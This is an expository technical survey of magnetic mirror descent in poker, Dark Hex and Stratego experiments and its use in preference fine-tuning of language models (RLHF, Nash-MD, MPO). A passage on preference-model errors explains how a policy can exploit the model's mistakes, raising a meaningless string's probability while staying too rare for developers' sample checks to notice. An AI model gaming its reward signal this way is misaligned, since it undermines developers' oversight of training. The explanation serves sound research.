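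Counterfactual values avoid the sudden jumps. They multiply each action value by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to the information state. For the player with the queen, this probability is (x + y)/2, which turns the values into x − y for calling and −(x + y)/2 for folding. Both change gradually with the opponent's policy. But counterfactual values are harder to estimate from sampled play, because the learner has to correct for the probabilities of earlier choices, and these corrections become very noisy in long games.

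Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, partly closed this gap between theory and practice. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Liu and colleagues proved that such a method can converge in self-play to a regularized equilibrium without counterfactual values. The guarantee covers only the best iterate, which means that some policy visited during training comes close to the equilibrium, but the final policy may not be close. Identifying the best policy requires a separate measure of quality, such as exploitability.

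### Learning from sampled payoffs

The linear rate also assumes exact scores. With bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff r of the action they took. A standard way to estimate the scores is to set q̂(a) = r/π(a) for that action and zero for the others. The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. If an action has probability 0.01 and always earns 1, its estimate is 100 in about one round in a hundred and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of about 10.

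Sokota and colleagues tested three estimators on their four Diplomacy matrix games, averaging each result over 30 runs. The first was the plain estimate, the second subtracted a running prediction to reduce noise, and the third used the running prediction directly as the score. The third is biased, but it generally gave the lowest exploitability. This is encouraging for neural networks, whose learned values are also biased.

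Another experiment compared magnetic mirror descent with Monte Carlo CFR, a sampling version of counterfactual regret minimization, on small sequential games. Monte Carlo CFR generally did better when magnetic mirror descent used the plain estimate. But Monte Carlo CFR had one advantage. Its update policy put 60% of its weight on uniform play, which keeps the estimates bounded, while magnetic mirror descent learned only from its own current policy.

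In all four games, Sokota and colleagues lowered the temperature as c/√t. Sampled payoffs are noisy and called for more regularization, so the researchers set c between 25 and 100 times higher than in the corresponding runs with exact scores. A uniform magnet at a high temperature keeps rare actions from becoming rarer, which limits the largest estimates.

### Fixed, annealed and moving magnets in small games

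The main tests with exact scores used Kuhn poker and three larger games. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board by placing stones, without seeing the opponent's stones. In the "abrupt" version, players who choose an occupied cell lose their turn. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in private and make rising bids about the result. Leduc poker has six cards of three ranks.

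Sokota and colleagues first checked convergence to regularized equilibria. For the sequence-form version, they used the game-theory program Gambit to compute these equilibria in Kuhn poker and in Dark Hex on a 2×2 board. The algorithm's divergence from them fell at a linear rate. Two other games were too large for Gambit to find this kind of equilibrium, so they measured the duality gap of the regularized game, which also fell at a linear rate. In the per-decision tests, which used a step size of α/10, convergence was roughly linear over long stretches.

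The next experiments compared the per-decision rule with CFR and CFR+ at finding Nash equilibria. For each action at every information state, CFR keeps a running total of how much more counterfactual value the action would have earned than the policy did. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. CFR+ also resets negative totals to zero after each update, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it starts doing well.

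With a uniform magnet, Sokota and colleagues lowered both the temperature and the step size during learning, on a separate schedule for each game.

| Game | Positions before the end | Step size ηₜ | Temperature αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 471 | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 8,176 | 2/√t | 1/√t |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | 1/√t | 5/√t |

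These schedules fall as fast as the one-shot guarantee allows for a power of t. The moving magnet instead used a temperature of 1, a step size of 0.1 and a trailing geometric average that gave the newest policy a weight of 0.05 in every game. At this rate, the old magnet's influence halves about every 14 updates.

CFR+ gave the strongest results, and Sokota and colleagues concluded that it remains the best choice for games small enough to store in a table. Both versions of magnetic mirror descent performed about as well as CFR or better, which no standard reinforcement learning algorithm had previously done on these benchmarks. In some cases, the moving magnet also appeared to converge much faster than annealing, and it did not need a separate schedule for each game. Four small games are too few to show that this advantage is general, but the results are consistent with the theory that a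 moving magnet makes the choice of temperature less important.

The gain was larger over Perolat and colleagues' earlier method, which Sokota and colleagues call F-FoReL (friction follow-the-regularized-leader). F-FoReL's best published result in Leduc poker was an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations, and magnetic mirror descent reached the same value in fewer than 1,000. These results come from separate experiments, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a more than 200-fold difference.

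Another test multiplied each step size by the probability of reaching the information state, to imitate learning from sampled games. This slows changes to rarely reached decisions, so the step size in Leduc poker had to start at 500 instead of 1. On average, the weighted and unweighted versions both converged at rates comparable to CFR's. Sokota and colleagues leave convergence proofs for all these variants to future work.

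### Neural networks in Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe

To test the rule with neural networks, Sokota and colleagues modified an existing implementation of PPO. They replaced its adaptive KL penalty with KL(π, πₜ) and added a term that pulls the policy toward uniform. Temperature and step size both fell as 1/√t, reaching 0.16 after one million steps of play and 0.05 after ten million. They compared this version against unmodified PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), with five training runs of each.

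The test games were Abrupt Dark Hex on a 3×3 board and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. Both were too large for the researchers to compute exploitability easily, so they trained an opponent against each finished agent for ten million steps with deep Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values. The opponent's average payoff is an approximate lower bound on exploitability, because training may not find the best reply.

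| Agent | Dark Hex, 1M steps | Dark Hex, 10M steps | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 1M steps | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 10M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NFSP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

In Dark Hex, the trained opponent won every game against the final PPO agents and 60% of its games against magnetic mirror descent. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, it averaged 0.74 against purely random play in Dark Hex and 0.78 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Random play did better against it than PPO did in both games.

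In direct matches of Dark Hex, however, magnetic mirror descent beat PPO by only 0.13 points per game, which means it won about 57% of the time. Against a simple program that always plays the first legal move, PPO won by 0.92 points per game and magnetic mirror descent by 0.66. An agent can therefore do well against particular opponents and still lose every game to one that has learned its weaknesses.

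The baselines were not fully tuned. PPO ran with default settings, and NFSP used settings from an example for Leduc poker. However, NFSP was given the legal moves, while the other two agents received a small penalty whenever they chose an illegal move, which was then replaced with a random legal one.

Later work suggests that PPO's poor results were due more to its settings than to the method. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, built tools to compute exact exploitability in five large games and did more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play, CFR and growing a population of best responses failed to outperform generic policy-gradient methods. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, describe the successful PPO runs as strongly regularized toward uniform play. A large enough ordinary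 entropy bonus can therefore provide much of the magnet's effect.

### NashPG and a periodically replaced magnet

Yu and colleagues tested whether a moving magnet improves on a fixed one when both use neural networks. Their algorithm, NashPG, trains with PPO and a KL penalty toward a reference policy, then copies the current policy into the reference and repeats. In most games, they kept each reference for 10,000 updates and used 25 references per run. The code differs from a standard PPO implementation by about 20 lines.

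Yu and colleagues note that their convergence proof does not cover NashPG, because NashPG applies the penalty at individual decisions instead of to complete plans, stops each stage after a fixed number of updates, and may be used on games in which every equilibrium leaves some actions unused. It also weights the penalty at each information state by how often play reaches that state, so the effective penalty changes with both players' policies.

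The first experiments varied the temperature in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Final exploitability was roughly U-shaped in temperature for NashPG, magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, and R-NaD. At low temperatures, all three had too little regularization to withstand the noise. High temperatures biased the fixed-magnet solution but mainly slowed the other two, which needed more stages than the training budget allowed.

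A temperature of 0.2 worked well for all three methods, so Yu and colleagues used it in the remaining tests. In games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, NashPG typically ended with lower exploitability than the fixed magnet, except in Kuhn poker, where the results were comparable. For three larger games, they reported NashPG's average payoff over 1,024 head-to-head matches against each rival, repeated with five training runs.

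| Game | Against a fixed magnet | Against R-NaD |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, five six-sided dice | +0.008 ± 0.035 | +0.163 ± 0.041 |
| Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em | +0.111 ± 0.023 | +0.104 ± 0.064 |
| Battleship | +0.004 ± 0.007 | +0.107 ± 0.008 |

NashPG clearly outperforms the fixed magnet only in hold'em. The fixed magnet also kept its full bias because the temperature stayed at 0.2, so the test does not show whether NashPG would beat a well-tuned annealing schedule.

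R-NaD also moves its magnet, so something else must explain its losses. Yu and colleagues replaced its usual update, neural replicator dynamics, with PPO and kept its changing references. This sometimes hurt performance in the smallest games but greatly improved it in larger ones, where the modified R-NaD came close to NashPG. In large games, then, the choice of optimizer can matter more than how the magnet enters the objective.

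### EMAgnet and games with many bad actions

A uniform magnet pulls the policy toward every action, including clearly bad ones. Maidment and colleagues tested a magnet that moves during training, so that its pull toward bad actions gradually fades. Their algorithm adds a penalty to PPO for the policy's distance from a second network, whose parameters are a trailing average of the policy's own.

Sokota and colleagues had averaged the policies themselves, which is impractical with a neural network because it would require a separate average at every information state. The penalty also uses forward KL instead of reverse KL.

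The experiments started from Kuhn poker, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and a form of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Each game also had two harder versions. The "forfeit" version adds an action to every decision, with a worse payoff than any normal outcome. In the "control" version, players must walk across a grid to the square for the action they want, and they forfeit if they don't reach a square in time.

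In the control version of rock-paper-scissors, players have four moves to reach one of three squares, each four steps away. Each square has at most six shortest routes, so at most 18 of the 5⁴ = 625 move sequences avoid a forfeit. Suppose normal actions score 0, a forfeit scores −2 and the temperature is 1. If the forfeit is a single extra action beside three normal ones, a player with a uniform magnet chooses it about 4% of the time. If the magnet is instead uniform over all 625 move sequences, it gives little weight to those that avoid a forfeit, and the player forfeits at least 82% of the time.

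Maidment and colleagues tuned each method with 700 sampled settings per game, then trained it with the best setting from 24 random starts. The uniform baselines lowered the temperature linearly or by a power law, and the linear schedule could also hold it constant. The table gives the mean final exploitability, averaged over the two players.

| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | Averaged magnet: current policy | Averaged magnet: the magnet itself |
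|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| with control | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| with control | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
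| with control | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, Maidment and colleagues found no significant advantage for any method. In the other eight games, either the current policy or the magnet had significantly lower exploitability than both baselines. The moving magnet also learned faster when most movement sequences failed. In the control version of rock-paper-scissors, it converged within two million steps, while the linear baseline made no progress for about seven million steps.

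Plots of the policies suggest why. When strongly pulled toward the uniform policy, the player kept forfeiting. By the time the temperature had fallen far enough to prevent this, too little regularization remained to encourage mixing, and the policy settled near a single action. The averaged magnet moved away from forfeiting along with the policy and kept its full strength. However, the tuning also allowed the runs with this magnet a small entropy bonus, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the moving magnet from that of a weak uniform one.

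The magnet often played better than the policy it was guiding. Its exploitability was significantly lower in four of the nine games, and in the control version of Goofspiel it was 0.105, compared with 0.280 for the current policy. In the control version of rock-paper-scissors, the current policy kept circling near the equilibrium instead of settling there, and averaging smooths out such movement. The practical choice for these runs was again an average, but of network parameters instead of policies, which requires only one extra network.

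Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information using plain policy-gradient self-play. They found a similar benefit from averaging the parameters, which consistently gave a stronger player. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### DeepNash and Ataraxos in Stratego

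In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. DeepNash was the first program to reach human-expert level, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It learned through self-play with R-NaD and did not search ahead during training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon platform.

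DeepNash moved the magnet in stages, with a gradual transition between them, as in Perolat and colleagues' earlier experiments. According to Maidment and colleagues, it also approximated each stage's solution with a moving average of the network's parameters. DeepNash was the first evidence that a moving magnet could work at such a scale, although the best human players remained stronger.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses a fixed magnet. Over 20 games, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

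Ataraxos's magnet for moves picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves. Choosing uniformly among all legal moves would instead favor the scout, which can travel any distance in a straight line and so often has more moves available. If a scout has eight legal moves and four other pieces have one each, uniform choice would select the scout 67% of the time, while the two-stage magnet selects it 20% of the time. A fixed magnet can thus include some knowledge of a game's structure without imitating any player. Ataraxos uses an ordinary entropy bonus for arranging the pieces.

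During training, the temperatures fall by power laws and the updates also become smaller. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe coordinating the strength of regularization with the size of updates as their core innovation for self-play. It follows the same logic as the step-size limit for one-shot games, where a weaker magnet requires smaller steps. The program's play remained underdeveloped when they lowered the temperature too slowly. If they lowered it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but lost the randomness it needed to keep learning, and often became easy to exploit.

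Ataraxos also applies magnetic mirror descent during play. Before each move, a separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program samples possible boards from these predictions. It plays out each candidate move on the sampled boards to estimate the move's score. It then applies the closed-form update once to the move probabilities for the current position and samples its move from the updated probabilities. This step can be larger than a training update, because the scores are more accurate and changing one position's probabilities doesn't alter the network's play elsewhere.

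Training the self-play networks took one week on 16 graphics processors. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues estimate that this used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash and 1/30 as many games. The result shows that superhuman play does not require a moving magnet, even in a game with many bad moves. It does not show that a fixed magnet is better, since Ataraxos also had a much faster simulator, different networks and search during play. Maidment and colleagues included the same kind of power-law schedule among their baselines, and it did poorly in all three control games. They did not test their moving magnet in Stratego, so no experiment yet compares the two approaches at that scale.

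## Human preferences as a two-player game

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it on example responses, so that it answers a prompt instead of continuing it. In the next stage, preference fine-tuning, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of response they pick.

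The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each response y a score r(y). They then train the language model to maximize its expected score minus α KL(π, ρ), where ρ is a reference policy. The solution is π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/α), which is also the limit of magnetic mirror descent when the scores never change. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

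Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into probabilities. If P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, then

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(y′) − r(y) ) ).

A response that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. The formula makes preferences transitive, so if most people prefer a to b and b to c, most must prefer a to c. The sizes of the first two majorities also determine the size of the third. If a beats b with odds of 2 to 1 and b beats c with the same odds, a must beat c with odds of 4 to 1.

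*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers this built-in transitivity a decisive disadvantage because real preferences may contain cycles. The alternative is to drop the scores and use the comparisons directly.

### The preference game

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and directly estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that people prefer y to y′. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. In the preference game, two policies each generate a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response.

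An equilibrium policy of this game wins at least half the time against any other policy. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee v. By the minimax theorem, each player's win rate in equilibrium is exactly v. The two win rates add up to one, so v is one half.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that voting theorists have studied this solution since the 1960s under the name "minimax winner". If one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a response, every equilibrium policy randomizes among responses, and among at least three if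 there are no ties.

The preference game and the Bradley–Terry model can disagree even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always answers blue. But a Bradley–Terry reward model effectively counts wins, so it ranks red first, because red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons and blue wins 6. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that limits this problem by showing that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single person labels each pair.

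### Three responses with cyclic preferences

The three-action game can describe three responses to one prompt. Suppose raters fall into three groups of equal size. One group ranks the responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the last c, a, b. Each rater's preferences are transitive, but two thirds of all raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle.

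In the original game, a beat b every time. Here it wins two thirds of the time, so every payoff is a third as far from one half. The equilibrium is still uniform, and the exploitability of the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) drops from 0.15 to 0.05. The regularized equilibrium depends on the scores divided by the temperature α, so shrinking the preferences to a third of their strength has the same effect as tripling α. A magnet therefore biases the result more when raters disagree than when they are unanimous.

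If the data cover all pairs equally, a Bradley–Terry model gives a, b and c the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Training on these scores would leave the policy equal to the reference policy, even if the reference strongly favored one response.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* considers groups that differ slightly in size. In its example, each of three types of rater has a strong preference within one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other pairs, and together their preferences form a cycle. If one type makes up 31.3% of raters and the other two 34.3% each, the equilibrium gives two responses a probability of 0.343 and the third 0.313. Maximizing reward instead always selects one response, and a tiny change in the shares can change which one. A KL penalty weakens this contrast. For these shares, the Bradley–Terry scores of the best and worst responses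 differ by only about 0.04, so at α = 0.2 the odds between them change by a factor of 1.22.

### How often cycles occur

Concern about cyclic preferences predates language models. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experiments and theory to argue that utility scores cannot represent people's preferences in many economic situations. Researchers still dispute whether individuals have cyclic preferences, since inconsistent answers can also come from random error. In preference fine-tuning, the main argument for expecting cycles is that combining many people's judgments can produce them.

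Liu, Long and colleagues show that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also show that when three or more raters rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability that some response beats all others falls toward zero, at a rate of about 1/√n for three raters. These results assume random rankings, but many real responses are plainly better or worse than others, and agreement about them makes cycles less likely.

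Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two anonymous models, contain some cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle among three of eight image generators. Model B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% of the time, and C beats B 51% of the time. Margins this small could be due to chance. Another generator, A, beats all seven others at least 60% of the time, so the equilibrium is to always pick A despite the cycle. Every dataset in the paper has a model that beats all the others, and the main text and search datasets contain no cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also found some cycles in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, and the example it describes involves three low-ranked models.

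These votes compare whole models across many prompts, which can hide cycles among responses to a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for cycles on individual prompts, using language models as judges. For a given trio of models, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had a rate of 21% to 23%. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles probably arose because it couldn't tell the responses apart. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all prompts and both orders of presentation, no cycles remained.

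Language models can also produce cyclic preferences by switching between criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's apparently incoherent choices may combine several coherent rankings, as a group's votes do.

Newer preference models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that compares two responses with an antisymmetric score, so swapping the responses reverses its sign. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested such a model on artificial cycles, constructed by, for instance, judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The test shows that the model can learn cycles but gives little evidence of how common they are.

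*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) defends reward models by arguing that they only need to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough to choose the best of several finished responses. In KL-penalized training, the size of the reward differences also matters, because the solution depends on exp(r(y)/α).

The available evidence suggests that cycles exist but are mostly weak, and they often involve options an equilibrium policy would avoid anyway. Stronger practical reasons to use the preference game may be that it follows majority preferences in cases like the color example and keeps payoffs between 0 and 1.

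### From poker to prompts

Because the preference game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides, as in the three-action game. Swamy and colleagues use this symmetry in Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The algorithm samples several outputs from the current policy and has a preference model compare every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight outputs. Each output's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, and any standard reinforcement learning method can then maximize this reward.

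SPO's guarantee, like mirror descent's, covers only the average of all past policies. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. It learned from fewer samples than methods that repeatedly retrain a reward model. On a task with cyclic preferences, it consistently found the mixed equilibrium, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behavior.

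The preference game is also simpler than poker in that each prompt starts a separate one-shot game without hidden cards, and a complete response is a single action. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the opponent makes no moves in between. The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses therefore equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the first policy. Penalizing each token this way gives exactly the penalty in the one-shot theory, unlike the per-decision rule in poker.

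But the number of actions is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. No program can store a separate probability for each one, so a neural network has to represent the policy for all prompts at once.

The payoffs come from a learned preference model instead of fixed rules, so the equilibrium is only as good as that model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that preference models should depend less on their training data than reward models do. A Bradley–Terry score summarizes how a response fares against the other responses in the data, so it can become outdated when the policy generates different ones. The probability that people prefer y to y′ doesn't depend on which other responses exist. But with limited data, a preference model can still be wrong about unfamiliar responses.

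### The reference model as magnet

A uniform magnet works in many card games, but in a language model it would pull the policy toward random strings of tokens. The natural magnet is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model that preference training starts from, because it already gives nearly all its probability to readable text.

The formula for the regularized equilibrium limits how far training can move away from this magnet. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* states the condition in terms of logits: the equilibrium adds q(y)/α to the reference policy's logit for each response y, where q(y) is the win rate of y against the equilibrium policy. For any two responses,

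π̂(y)/π̂(y′) = [ ρ(y)/ρ(y′) ] · exp( [q(y) − q(y′)]/α ).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the relative odds can change by a factor of at most exp(1/α). The limit is about 148 at α = 0.2 and about 22,000 at α = 0.1. If the reference policy is a million times more likely to write y′ than y, then at α = 0.2 the trained policy is still at least 6,700 times more likely to write y′, however much better y is.

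The same bound shows why a uniform magnet fails. If one string in a million were a good response, a policy with a uniform magnet and α = 0.2 would write a good response at most 0.015% of the time. The true share is far smaller than one in a million.

In practice, the change is often well below the limit. Suppose the responses to a prompt are either good or bad, good ones always beat bad ones, and two responses of the same kind tie. If the policy writes a good response with probability g, the win rates are

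q(good) = ½g + (1 − g),  q(bad) = ½(1 − g).

Their difference is one half for every value of g, so the odds of a good response increase by a factor of exp(1/(2α)), or about 12 at α = 0.2. If the reference policy produces good responses 1% of the time, the regularized equilibrium produces them only 11% of the time.

Replacing the magnet with each new equilibrium multiplies these factors, so after n replacements the relative odds can differ from those of the original reference by a factor of up to exp(n/α). The next table continues the example at α = 0.2, with each regularized game solved exactly.

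| Replacements | Share of good responses | Limit on the change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 11% | 148 |
| 2 | 60% | 22,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.3 million |

A fixed magnet with a temperature of 0.2/3, or about 0.067, would also reach 95% here. As in other games, moving the magnet has the effect of a lower temperature without the need for smaller steps.

Temperatures in the preference game are not comparable with those in reward-based training. If good responses beat bad ones 99% of the time instead of always, α = 0.2 in the preference game still multiplies their odds by about 12. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score good responses ln 99, or about 4.6 points, higher than bad ones, and the same temperature would then multiply their odds by almost ten billion.

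The bounds also assume that the KL penalty is summed over all the tokens in a response. If an implementation averages it over the T tokens instead, the effective temperature falls to α/T and the limit rises to exp(T/α). For a response of 100 tokens, that limit is too large to matter in practice.

### Errors in the preference model

Keeping the policy close to the reference introduces a bias if the goal is the exact equilibrium of the preference game. Wang and colleagues argue that a regularized equilibrium may fail to reflect true human preferences. But training finds an equilibrium of the game defined by the learned preference model, and wherever that model is wrong, finding the game's exact equilibrium is a different goal from reflecting human preferences.

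*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons to stay near the reference policy. The preference model may be more accurate on the kind of responses the reference policy generates, and developers may already know that the reference policy is safe. Reward-based training has a related problem called over-optimization, in which a policy gets higher scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

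A preference model can also make this kind of mistake. Suppose it wrongly predicts that one meaningless string beats every other response. The exact equilibrium policy of the learned game then always outputs that string. If the string's probability is one in a billion under the reference policy, it is still only about 12 in a billion under the equilibrium with a fixed magnet and α = 0.2.

Moving the magnet gradually removes the protection. The calculation used for good responses gives the string a probability of 33% after eight replacements and 86% after nine. For most of this time, the string is so rare that developers checking sampled responses would probably not see it. Replacing the magnet therefore corrects the reference policy's bias but also lets the policy exploit errors in the preference model. The number of replacements worth making depends on how well the preference model judges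 responses that the original reference policy almost never produces.

### Nash-MD

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduced Nash-MD for preference games with a fixed reference policy. Like magnetic mirror descent, it starts each step from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference. The difference is the opponent. With mₜ for the mixture and η̄ for the step size, the two updates are

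magnetic mirror descent: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp( η̄ P(y ≻ πₜ) ),

Nash-MD: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp( η̄ P(y ≻ mₜ) ).

Magnetic mirror descent scores each response against the current policy, while Nash-MD scores it against a mixture of the current policy and the reference. In the original three-action game, with a uniform reference, α = ½ and η̄ = 1, the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the reference give the mixture (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). Against this mixture, a, b and c score 0.571, 0.360 and 0.569, and Nash-MD's new policy is (0.505, 0.289, 0.206). Magnetic mirror descent gives (0.519, 0.259, 0.223). The KL divergence from equilibrium is 0.070 for Nash-MD and 0.072 for magnetic mirror descent, so the two methods differ little after one step in this case.

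The guarantees differ much more. Each step of Nash-MD satisfies

KL(π̂, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − η̄α) KL(π̂, πₜ) + 2η̄²,

where π̂ is the regularized equilibrium. With a constant step size, the last term limits the guaranteed accuracy to about 2η̄/α. If the step size instead shrinks as 2/(α(t+2)), the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(α²(T+1)). At α = 0.2, this guarantees a divergence below 0.001 after about 200,000 steps. Magnetic mirror descent with its largest allowed step, starting from the reference, has the same guarantee after 53. Both figures assume exact win rates and a separate probability for every response.

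*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* emphasizes that Nash-MD's rate doesn't depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy, unlike a rate proved for MTPO. MTPO plays against the current policy and has the same update as magnetic mirror descent, up to a change of step size. The dependence would make MTPO's rate useless for language models, where some responses are extremely unlikely. But it comes from the proof rather than the update, since the linear rate that Sokota and colleagues proved for magnetic mirror descent doesn't involve the smallest probability.

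Nash-MD-PG, a version for neural networks, replaces the exact update with policy-gradient steps. Its developers tested it on text summarization, with a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. They varied the reference policy's weight in the opponent's mixture separately from the KL penalty. A weight of 0.125 worked best, and that model won 59% of comparisons against a model trained against its own current policy and 60% against an RLHF model. A model trained only against the reference policy won 15% against the RLHF model.

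The researchers did not tune each method separately, and they caution that the comparison with RLHF does not show which approach is better. Their results also contain a cycle in which the RLHF model beats the self-play model, the self-play model beats a Nash-MD-PG model with a weight of 0.5, and that model beats the RLHF model. The largest margin in the cycle is about one percentage point, and the best model beats all three.

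Nash-MD converges to the regularized equilibrium, so the odds bound applies to its final policy. INPO, a later algorithm, targets the same equilibrium. COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization instead replace the reference policy during training to approach the equilibrium of the original preference game.

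## Magnetic Preference Optimization: the algorithm and its guarantee

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) trains a language model with magnetic mirror descent and periodically makes the current policy the new magnet. Wang and colleagues designed it to produce a single model close to the equilibrium of the original preference game, so that developers would not have to store past models or accept the bias of a fixed reference policy. The convergence theorems assume that both players keep learning throughout each round, but the published algorithm trains against an opponent that stays fixed until the magnet changes. In a game with cyclic preferences, this difference can make successive magnets spiral away from the equilibrium instead of toward it.

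### One round of training

MPO starts from a fine-tuned model, a preference model and a collection of prompts. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as both magnet and opponent. Each update has four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response y and the frozen copy writes a response y′.
2. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′), and every token in y receives this probability as its reward.
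3. The program computes an advantage for each token by adding up the rewards from that token onward and subtracting a baseline.
4. The program takes several gradient steps to increase

   expected advantage − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

After Tₖ updates, the current policy replaces the frozen copy and the next round begins. Because the preference game is symmetric, MPO trains one policy instead of two, and the frozen copy is the only other policy it must store.

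The baseline reduces noise by accounting for how well the policy usually does on a prompt. A response that wins 60% of the time is good if the policy usually wins 40% on that prompt, but poor if it usually wins 80%. Wang and colleagues use the ReMax baseline, which is the reward of one extra response that the policy writes by always choosing its most likely next token. They also suggest averaging the rewards of other sampled responses or setting the baseline to one half.

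One KL term pulls the policy toward the magnet, and the other penalizes moving away from the current policy. For each term, the program compares the two policies' next-token probabilities at every position in the response and sums the divergences. Like MDPO, MPO takes several gradient steps per update, four in the experiments.

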